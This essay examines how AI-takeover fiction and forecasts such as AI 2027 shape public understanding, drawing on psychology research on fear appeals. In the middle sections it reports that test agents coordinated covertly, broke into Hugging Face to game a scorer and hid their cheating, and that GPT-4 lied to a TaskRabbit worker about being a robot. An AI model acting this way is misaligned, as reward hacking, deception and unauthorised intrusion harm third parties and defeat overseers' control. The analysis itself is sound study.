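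Urban's first post, not the Turry story, describes an AI that covers the last stretch to superintelligence in 90 minutes and ends up 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Muehlhauser pointed out that a lot of knowledge comes from dealing with the world, which often means waiting for a slow natural process to finish. Even a one-second experiment is slow compared with a fast computer. He added that only a minority of experts expected a very quick jump from human-level AI to superintelligence.

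These corrections are weaker evidence against stories than they seem, because the sentences Muehlhauser corrected come from Urban's explanations, not his story. The plainest mistake on Muehlhauser's list, the claim that scientists had recently emulated a flatworm's brain, also comes from the explanations. Corrections can also go out of date. Urban said that many groups were trying to build AI that improves itself, and Muehlhauser replied that almost nobody was working on the kind that could cause an intelligence explosion, but in 2026 Urban's version is closer to the truth.

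Urban had also tried to prevent the most common misunderstanding. He told readers that nobody warning about AI was worried about machines turning evil as they do in films, because evil is a human concept. Muehlhauser thanked him for this, as he was tired of explaining it even to AI scientists. Urban repeated the warning in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, then described an AI that turns the galaxy into paper clips because its only goal is to make them. But his own story gives the machine a name and calls it "she", and readers may remember that character better than the warning.

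### Film plots and the summer of 2026

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a broader complaint in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI in 2024. He begins with *The Imitation Game*, a film in which Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German code within minutes, with about six colleagues helping. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their methods. Lee thinks stories of AI doom simplify history in the same way, with one moment that changes everything, one machine that matters, and an assumption that the machine will want things as people do. He mainly criticizes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but he also applies the point about human wants to later writers.

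Lee expected AI to do more and more of the work of building AI, without any clear moment at which it took over from human programmers. His evidence was Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, in which he counted more than 30 places where Meta had used earlier Llama models to filter or produce training data. Although AI was already helping to build AI, the number of people credited had risen from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1.

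That has held up fairly well. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the speed-up was gradual and nobody can name the day it began. However, Lee also expected each generation of AI to make the next only a little easier to create, and a doubling of pace is a larger effect than that. Progress can also run away without a turning point if each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last, since no single doubling stands out from the others.

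On the idea of a lone machine, Lee argues that companies run many copies of a model because the world has far more computing power than one copy could use. If everyone has a superhuman assistant, he says, a person threatened by a rogue chatbot can ask their own chatbot for help. This should limit how much power any one copy can gain.

In July 2026, many AI copies worked together in a break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what led to it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, on a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some received impossible tasks by accident, and many of these looked for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for other agents. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents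 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Lee was right to expect many copies, but these copies pooled their work instead of keeping one another in check. This only partly answers his argument, because the agents were all taking the same test and most of the activity came from a single model. They therefore had good reason to cooperate, which assistants working for rival customers might not have.

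Events have weakened Lee's argument about ambition more. He thinks people imagine AI systems as virtual humans with greed and long-term plans, but that useful systems need only limited freedom. Waymo's self-driving software can cross a double yellow line to get around a parked car, but it doesn't choose its customers or set the fares. In the same way, people can leave tactics to an AI and keep the big decisions for themselves. Lee imagines a science chatbot suggesting that an experiment would go faster if somebody hacked into another organization's data center, and he says there would be no reason to give the chatbot the power to do the hacking.

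OpenAI's agents worked roughly as Lee recommends. People chose the goal, passing the test, and the agents chose the tactics, which came to include breaking into another company. Their motives were as narrow as he would have predicted. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked in order to trick it. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many worked on hiding their cheating from the scorer. Lee was right that AI systems needn't have human ambitions, but he was wrong to find that so reassuring, because agents with narrow motives still broke into a company.

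The Turry story matches the real case fairly well. Both involve a petty goal, means far out of proportion to it, and confinement that failed. But the story is wrong to show a lone genius. The real agents divided up the work, sent each other questions, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The closest thing to a main character was an agent that acted as an organizer and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

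The agents also made a large mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them, so they kept looking for a way around the check. Hundreds of agents attacked a company in the attempt, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. This mistake is hard to fit into a story about a brilliant machine.

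This account also has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

### Losing control without a big scene

Some of the researchers most worried about AI have never believed that a takeover would look like it does in films. Christiano opens his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* with the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, then says that failure probably won't look like that.

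The essay describes two ways things could go wrong. In one, AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police department can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, so a powerful system might reduce the reports without reducing crime itself. The same problem applies to a company's profits and a voter's satisfaction. As more of society runs this way, the figures keep looking better while people lose track of what is really happening, and no single day would prompt anyone to call for help.

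In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence gives a system a good reason to perform well in training. These systems behave well for as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Then a war or some other shock makes many automated systems fail at once, and people can't get control back. This account includes a sudden event, but it follows years of people handing over more and more control, and no single machine has to plan it.

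Understanding AI describes similar accounts by Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who also write about AI risk, in which people create billions of AI systems that gradually become richer and more powerful than humans. Lee suspects that these accounts also depend on thinking of AI as a greedy, ambitious kind of person. That may be true of some versions, but the police department in Christiano's essay can go wrong because of a badly chosen target, even if the AI has no ambition.

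Accounts of gradual takeover make poor stories. A film can show everyone choking on the same afternoon much more easily than it can show crime statistics slowly ceasing to reflect actual crime. A general audience that learns about takeover only from stories will therefore hear mostly about sudden takeovers, even if each story is careful about its facts.

### How a true story loses its humans

Stories about real events can mislead too, because people leave out details. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told one on the television show *Morning Joe* about GPT-4, an OpenAI model. He said OpenAI had tested whether it could solve CAPTCHAs, the warped-letter puzzles that websites use to block bots, and it couldn't. So it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no, it had a vision impairment,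 and the worker helped. One of the hosts called this terrifying. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the story is wildly misleading, and Harari also told it on *The Daily Show* and in *The New York Times*.

ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and later became METR, published the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher clicked for it and typed back what was on the screen.

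The worker opened the account, but another CAPTCHA blocked the login. The model proposed passing it to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher deleted that and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. When the model went back to the worker, he asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and it produced the vision impairment excuse without any help. The worker sent the answer, but the puzzle had already expired. The researcher ended the test, and GPT-4 never logged in.

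ARC Evals had a good reason to help, since it wanted to explore abilities just beyond what the models of the time could manage alone. But Harari's version leaves out the hint, the failure and the people who suggested hiring somebody, and each omission makes the model look more independent than it was. It also leaves out the wider result, reported by Vice, that the researchers found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

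Harari described the lie accurately, and it supported his argument that AI can manipulate people. "Wildly misleading" is a fair description of his account of who took the initiative, but not of his account of the deception. Quanta Magazine also corrected its debunking four days after publication, because the first version had misdescribed how humans guided the model.

The Hugging Face story also changed, and much faster. An early report in The Decoder, based on OpenAI's account, said the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. About a month later, METR concluded that most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about the scoring, although some looked for solutions.

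Debunking a story can leave people with a new misconception. The article in Quanta Magazine concludes that there is no reason to fear an AI that develops a will to live and then tricks or destroys us, unless we tell it to. It relies mainly on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks a system would care about its own survival only if it had something like a living body, which has to keep working to hold itself together. He may be right. Some of the agents in July deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved, which does not suggest a will to live. But they were still part of a large unauthorized operation that nobody had told them to start. Someone who learned in April that AI misbehaves only when researchers set it up to would have been badly prepared for that operation.

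### Scholars who picture it too

Some researchers, like general audiences, imagine AI as a kind of person. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk to identify the assumptions behind them. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers only loosely related to the subject. At least two of the three authors read each remaining paper.

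The reviewers report that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and that a considerable proportion connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Another divides history into the time before and after machines become self-conscious. The reviewers complain that such papers usually assume machines will become conscious without explaining how. They also found that almost none discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, money and politics. If they are right, cutting the dramatic scenes from a takeover story won't necessarily remove the human-like machine, which also appears in journal articles without such scenes.

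The review is less informative about how common the problem is, mostly saying "many" or "a considerable proportion" without giving a count. It also covers only papers in the two databases, although it acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Christiano's essay, for example, which has neither a conscious machine nor a malicious one, first appeared on an online forum.

The paper also argues that attention should move from possible catastrophes to the way AI works in society now. It describes some of the work it discusses as almost messianic, and concludes that the futures in that work are closer to "wishful worries" than to anything policymakers should put first. This view seems to affect what it counts as treating AI like a human. One of its examples is a paper that says a dangerous system would probably have to be better than people at things like planning, persuasion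 and hacking. That claim compares abilities and assumes nothing about feelings. Given what happened in July, it would be odd to call hacking a human trait that scholars have merely projected onto machines. The examples about mortality and self-consciousness are much stronger, and they support the narrower point that some academics have put a film character into their theories.

### Learning mistakes from fiction

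None of this shows that audiences believe what a story gets wrong. Psychologists have tested that directly, though on topics other than AI. In experiments by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues, students read short stories containing some false remarks about the real world. A character might mention in passing that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. On a later general knowledge test, students who had read the false remarks gave more of the matching wrong answers, even about fairly well-known facts.

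Marsh and Lisa Fazio then tried to prevent this in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning students that the stories might contain errors didn't help. Nor did making the stories easier to read, which should have left students more attention for checking. Only having them press a key every time they noticed an error helped, and it reduced the effect without removing it. It seems that people can check a story as they read, but don't unless something keeps reminding them.

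Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) ran a similar study with popular history films, in *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*. Students read accurate texts about historical events and watched film clips that partly agreed with the texts and partly contradicted them. A week later, they remembered more of the facts the film got right than when they had only read the text. But where the film was wrong, they often gave its version and believed it had come from the text. A general warning that such films can be inaccurate did little to prevent these mistakes, but a specific warning about what the film had changed greatly reduced them.

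These results support part of the critics' case, since people do pick up false details from fiction, even with the correct information in front of them. The film experiment also supports the other side, because the clips helped people remember what was true. Neither set of experiments tested anything much like a belief about how takeover would happen. A belief such as "AI would have to hate us first" is a whole way of thinking about machines, and it might be easier or harder to correct than a single factual claim such as "The adviser was French."

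If the results do carry over, a line at the top of a takeover story saying it is fiction would achieve very little, because that warning is general. Urban's remark about evil machines is closer to a specific warning, since it names the mistake. But nobody can give a specific warning without knowing which parts of the story are wrong. Historians can list a film's errors because the events are over. People who explain takeover can already tell an audience that the machine needn't hold a grudge and that there would probably be many copies of it. They can't yet correct a story's timeline, because they can't say whether takeover would take an afternoon or twenty years.

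## AI 2027 and the effect of naming a year

*AI 2027* has left a better record of how people understood it than any other takeover story. Its authors have published what they believed at each stage, and journalists, officials and critics have said publicly what they took it to mean.

### The text of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells its story in dated chapters that each cover a few months. In mid-2025, AI assistants can order a burrito, but few people use them. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds enormous data centers and increasingly capable programming models, and early in 2027 China steals one of the models. Over that year AI takes over the coding and then the research, and by December it is superintelligent. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety work. An employee quits and leaks a memo to The New York Times, and a committee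 of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, the AI comes to run nearly everything while people keep signing the approvals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and the AI turns out to have the goals people wanted. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that a single ending might have made the team look surer than it was. The team wanted a happy ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't think of realistic politics that would allow it, so in the published version people barely succeed.

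*AI 2027* accompanies its story with a side panel of numerical forecasts for each point in the scenario and five appendices on computing power, security, AI's goals, the date of advanced AI and the speed of takeoff. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a footnote, they said that their own median dates were later than 2027. Alexander subtitled the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

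Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a dramatized video for a mass audience. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and referred to it in a May 2025 interview when discussing the AI race with China. Lifland had put the chance of a reception that big at about 10%.

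### Two honest answers to "when?"

The modal year for an event is the single most likely one. The median year is the first year by the end of which it is at least 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The chances add up to 48% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030, so the median year is 2030. This forecaster can honestly give 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median, while thinking there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

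The median is often later than the mode in forecasts like this, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it. Anyone who compared this forecaster's modal year from last spring with the median year today would report a three-year delay, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

Writing a scenario step by step also tends to produce an early date, because a scenario has no obvious place for delays that nobody can identify in advance. One forum commenter compared it to planning a project, where the steps you list add up to four months but you tell your boss six, because something you can't predict will go wrong.

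Lifland also pointed out the opposite problem. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, but over two years the chance of at least one such surprise is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the story is more likely than not to miss one. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, though critics would then have had more to mock.

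When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They all still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it.

### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 when they published it and were now a bit later still, at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

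In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as a retraction. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", and that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt deceived.

If Krishnan thought AI 2027 had promised AGI in 2027, he misread it, which is striking because an adviser's job includes reading such things carefully. But others misread it too, and the title encouraged the mistake. Marcus fairly pointed out from the start that the future would almost certainly not go as AI 2027 described, and its authors agreed.

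However, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved by only about two years, too little to show that AGI would not arrive by January 2029. Lifland said in early 2026 that Kokotajlo still saw a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Someone who had heard that the scenario was "postponed" would probably not have guessed that the chance was that high.

On 22 November, seven and a half months after publication, the team added a note near the top of the website saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year, with somewhat later medians.

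### The January headlines

At the end of December the team released a new forecasting model, which readers could adjust on a website. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. The Guardian reported this in January 2026 as an expert delaying the "possible destruction of humanity", and other papers followed. The Irish Examiner's version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of the Guardian story, gave the new dates as the early 2030s, instead of 2027, for AI that can code on its own, and 2034 for superintelligence.

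The magazine Inc. made a worse mistake in an article that a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). The article told readers that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI is not yet superintelligent by then, and in one of the two endings, people die in 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several papers had implied the team was confident about 2027, which it never was. The papers had also compared the old modal year with new medians, the same mistake that makes an unchanged forecast look like a three-year delay. And they had attributed the new website's default dates to Kokotajlo, when those dates came from the settings of Lifland, who expected everything to take longer.

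The 2034 date seems to combine all of this with a change of milestone, since it was for superintelligence, not AGI. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his modal year from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. Both shifts are smaller than the seven-year delay that comparing 2034 with 2027 suggests.

The journalists were right that the forecasts had moved later. The team accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year, so reporters would have had to search for the right pair of numbers. The website showed whose settings it was using next to the graphs, but reporters missed this. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

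The correction didn't reach everybody. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years were wrong, and the team had been moving its dates earlier for six months.

### Slower, then faster

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. It calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65. At that pace, a year of the scenario's events would take about 18 months, and the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

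The results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October, four months later than in the scenario. The authors judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace.

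The 65% also depends on how you average. Grouping the predictions by type gives between 58% and 66%, but counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and, to their credit, prefer the lower figures. They published the individual grades in a spreadsheet.

One of the scenario's low scores was for its prediction of how much AI speeds up research. This was mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which put the actual starting point below the one the scenario assumed. The AI Futures Project has suggested that the score is arguably too harsh.

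By July, with more data, the estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%. The team also counted some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

Meanwhile the forecasts had turned round. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that AI's progress at coding had been faster than they expected. They now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, where they had previously said five and a half, and Kokotajlo was particularly impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By this they mean AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers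 than stop using AI for coding. Their medians for AGI moved earlier by about a year and a half:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

METR then reported on Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from its estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of roughly 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

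The team's new headline forecast was for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now thought this would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their post's title ended with "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

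A forecast that moves this far because of one report on one company deserves some caution, particularly as METR was so unsure of the figure. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

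Naam thinks the scenario was wrong about what AI can do, regardless of its dates. According to a chart published with the scenario, AI should by now be able to do tasks that take a person months. Naam calculates that this is more than a hundred times the length of the real research tasks AI can do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that AI was progressing on METR's test tasks at 1.04 times the speed their model implied.

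The two findings are compatible because test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam notes that the *AI 2027* team had warned of such a gap, though not of one this large. Events have roughly matched the forecast on METR's test tasks, lagged behind it on a broad range of measures, and run ahead of it on the speed-up at Anthropic. AI's ability to work unaided on real research has fallen far short of the forecast. It is still unclear which of these matters most, and 2027 hasn't begun.

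### The title

The choice of 2027 was partly practical. Lifland says it was Kokotajlo's median when they started, Kokotajlo had the final say on the project, and moving a nearly finished story to 2028 would have been a lot of work. The other authors thought 2027 plausible enough to go along with it. Getting attention wasn't an explicit consideration, according to Lifland, though the importance of telling people that things could get strange very soon may have played some part.

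The year went into the title after a survey of the team. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had held up well. His third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thinks only the third would have been better than the title they used.

Critics objected that most people would remember only the year. In December 2025, in the discussion under his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky wrote that he had shaken his head at the title *AI 2027*. He thought the authors were playing the prophet for short-term gain and would lose their credibility when 2027 came, which would hurt people who had been more careful. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had asked Yudkowsky for advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected.

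A commenter on another forum predicted that if 2027 passed quietly, people would say that tech types are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. The commenter would have preferred a year between 2028 and 2030. Someone else suggested renaming the scenario "If AI was 2027", since many people would only ever learn its name. Kokotajlo shared the worry but was reluctant to rename the scenario, because that seemed like a big step to take just to repeat what the team had been saying since the beginning.

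The best defense of the title is that the exact year won't matter much. If AI is transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will complain that the date was slightly off. If it plainly isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would only have delayed the embarrassment. This is a reasonable defense of the authors' reputation, but it doesn't help a reader who plans around a particular year.

Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" had made people focus on dates more than the team anticipated. He thought many readers had still moved in the right direction, towards believing that AI takeoff could happen quickly, while others fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that the year wasn't the team's median forecast.

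### The modelling behind the story

A blogger and physicist who writes as titotal made a different complaint in mid-2025. Unlike many short stories about AI, AI 2027 came with research appendices, simulation code and impressive graphs. The blogger suspected that this combination explained why it spread so far and was taken seriously, and decided to check the code for the forecast of when AI would surpass human programmers.

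That forecast extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one of its two main curves, the length starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity by then, whatever length it starts from. If AI in 2025 could complete only nanosecond-long tasks, the curve would reach ten-year tasks less than a year later than it does when starting from 15 minutes.

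On this curve, the answer depends surprisingly little on the abilities of real AI systems in 2025 and a great deal on the 10% figure. titotal found little justification for that figure and pointed out that the simulations used exactly 10% every time, with no allowance for uncertainty.

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it was published, accepted some of its points and changed the model. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 after those corrections and new evidence that AI had been helping programmers less than people thought. But Lifland told AXRP that titotal was too dismissive of the whole exercise, and that the errors in one forecast don't show that detailed scenarios are worthless.

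That's a fair reply, but Lifland's account of how the team worked supports titotal's main charge more than the curve does. The team wrote the appendices on dates and takeoff speed fairly late, when changing the story's timeline would have taken too much work. Lifland says the appendices mostly explained the authors' reasoning, and that the team didn't run the numbers first and then write a story to match. Many readers must have assumed that a model had produced the year 2027, but it came from Kokotajlo's judgment, which has a decent record. One of the graphs published with the scenario also mistakenly showed a steeper curve than the model implied.

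### AI 2040

In July 2026 the team published another scenario, *AI 2040*. Its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, propose delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios reported that they would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Lifland had described the planned scenario as partly a recommendation, in which the US government acts as the authors hope it will. Humanity gets lucky in the happy ending of *AI 2027*, whereas *AI 2040* describes what it would take to have a very good chance of a good outcome.

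The 2027 in the first title is the year the team thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive, while the 2040 in the second is the year they would like superintelligence to arrive. Somebody who sees only the titles could easily conclude that the team has pushed its forecast back by 13 years, when its forecast is now earlier than it was in January.

### A good forecast and an understood one

A forecast can be good even if its readers misunderstand it, so grading it against events doesn't measure what they believed. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, a forecaster who gave that year a 20% chance won't have been refuted, but a reader who took the forecast as a promise will feel cheated. If AI does take over research in 2027, the same reader will feel vindicated, despite having been too confident in 2025.

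Nobody seems to have surveyed those beliefs. The evidence comes from people who wrote about the scenario, and they aren't typical readers, because journalists need a headline and Marcus was already a critic. Still, the misunderstandings in their writing were large, and not all of them exaggerated the danger. In 2025 people mistook a possible year for a predicted one. In 2026 the press exaggerated the delay, so someone who relied on Voss in October would have expected AGI four or five years later than Kokotajlo did.

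It is less clear that drama caused these mistakes. The Inc. article did get the plot wrong, placing the deaths three years too early. But most of the errors in January came from a website of graphs and adjustable settings with no characters, the kind of plain explanation that critics of stories usually recommend. The confusion over 2027 came from a number in a title, and a dry technical report called "AGI 2027" could have caused it too.

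## What fear does to an audience

The second premise of the case against stories is that they frighten people in harmful ways. Showing that people are frightened doesn't establish this, because fear can fit the facts. When a doctor tells a patient that a lump is cancer, the patient may be terrified, but nobody blames the way the doctor delivered the news.

The fear that a story adds to the facts counts against it. Two people might both sleep badly after learning about AI takeover, one because she worked through Christiano's argument and concluded that there was a 10% chance, the other because he watched a film in which a machine hunts a family through a dark house. If both were then given a flat summary of the claims behind what they had heard, and understood it, the first would probably stay about as worried as before. If the second mostly calmed down, most of his fear came from the film's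 dramatization rather than its claims. The test would be hard to run because a flat summary might also calm people by failing to sink in, which defenders of stories think usually happens.

Real examples tend to mix the two kinds of fear. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became An Apocaloptimist* is a 2026 documentary about what AI might do to the world. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes three lines from its trailer. In one, a speaker is "absolutely not" confident that things will go right. That fits the evidence, since hardly any informed person claims to be sure. In another, a speaker knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. This may be accurate, but it leaves out how many researchers think so, and a viewer with no training in AI can't supply that information. The third calls AI the last mistake humanity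 will ever get to make, which assumes that the disaster will happen.

### When a scare leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The standard account of why some work and others fail is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, first published in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains the model as two judgments that people make one after the other.

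People who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there. Witte's example is radon, a naturally occurring gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded, because people didn't believe the gas would hurt them.

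If the threat does seem serious, people then judge whether a remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. Psychologists call these two judgments together efficacy. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy some, which Witte calls controlling the danger. But if a person thinks it's too late for sunscreen, they will control the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk, or deciding that the message is manipulative.

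In this model, the threat determines how strongly people react, while efficacy determines whether they try to deal with the danger or only with their fear. If people have moderate confidence in the remedy, making the threat scarier helps up to a point, after which they give up on the danger and attend only to their fear. A storyteller who makes the catastrophe worse without adding anything people can do might therefore lead worried viewers to stop watching.

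Witte puts fallout from nuclear weapons among the hazards that people find very threatening and feel unable to do much about. AI takeover is probably another. People facing such hazards seem to want to hear about remedies. After the Chernobyl accident, pollsters asked people near two French nuclear power stations what information they wanted. Only 11% wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

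The model fits less well when the remedy is political. Witte suggests that people who live next to a reactor may handle their fear through angry protests, and classes this with denial as a way of avoiding the danger. But if only a government can make the reactor safer, protesting may be the most practical thing its neighbours can do. Likewise, someone who protests outside an AI company's office might be avoiding the danger or trying to reduce it, and we can't tell which from the model.

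### What the experiments found

Fear appeals usually work, at least in experiments. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, so the average person who got the more frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

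Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one had an effect of 0.21. This supports Witte's claim that efficacy helps, but not the other half of his account, since messages without such a statement still worked on average. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that messages that don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire and found none.

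That conclusion is about averages, and individual experiments varied widely. One tested messages urging people to get help for bulimia. The effect was 1.40 when the message described getting help as easy and −0.60 when it described it as difficult, so in the second case the scare made people less likely to seek help. Each figure came from only 22 people, so this may be chance, but it is what Witte would predict.

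The meta-analysis also found that more fear isn't always better. In the 21 samples that compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, the difference was −0.05, or practically nothing. The margin of error was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24, but there is no sign here that a writer who has already worried readers gains anything by frightening them more.

A 1974 experiment tested warnings meant to frighten people away from marijuana and from a fictional drug. The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on people who didn't use it and, if anything, a slightly negative one on people who did. The warning about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest among the studies collected. In this research, a warning "works" if people move towards its recommendation, whether or not the threat is real. People who know nothing about a subject may be the easiest to scare,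 and most of the public knows very little about AI takeoff.

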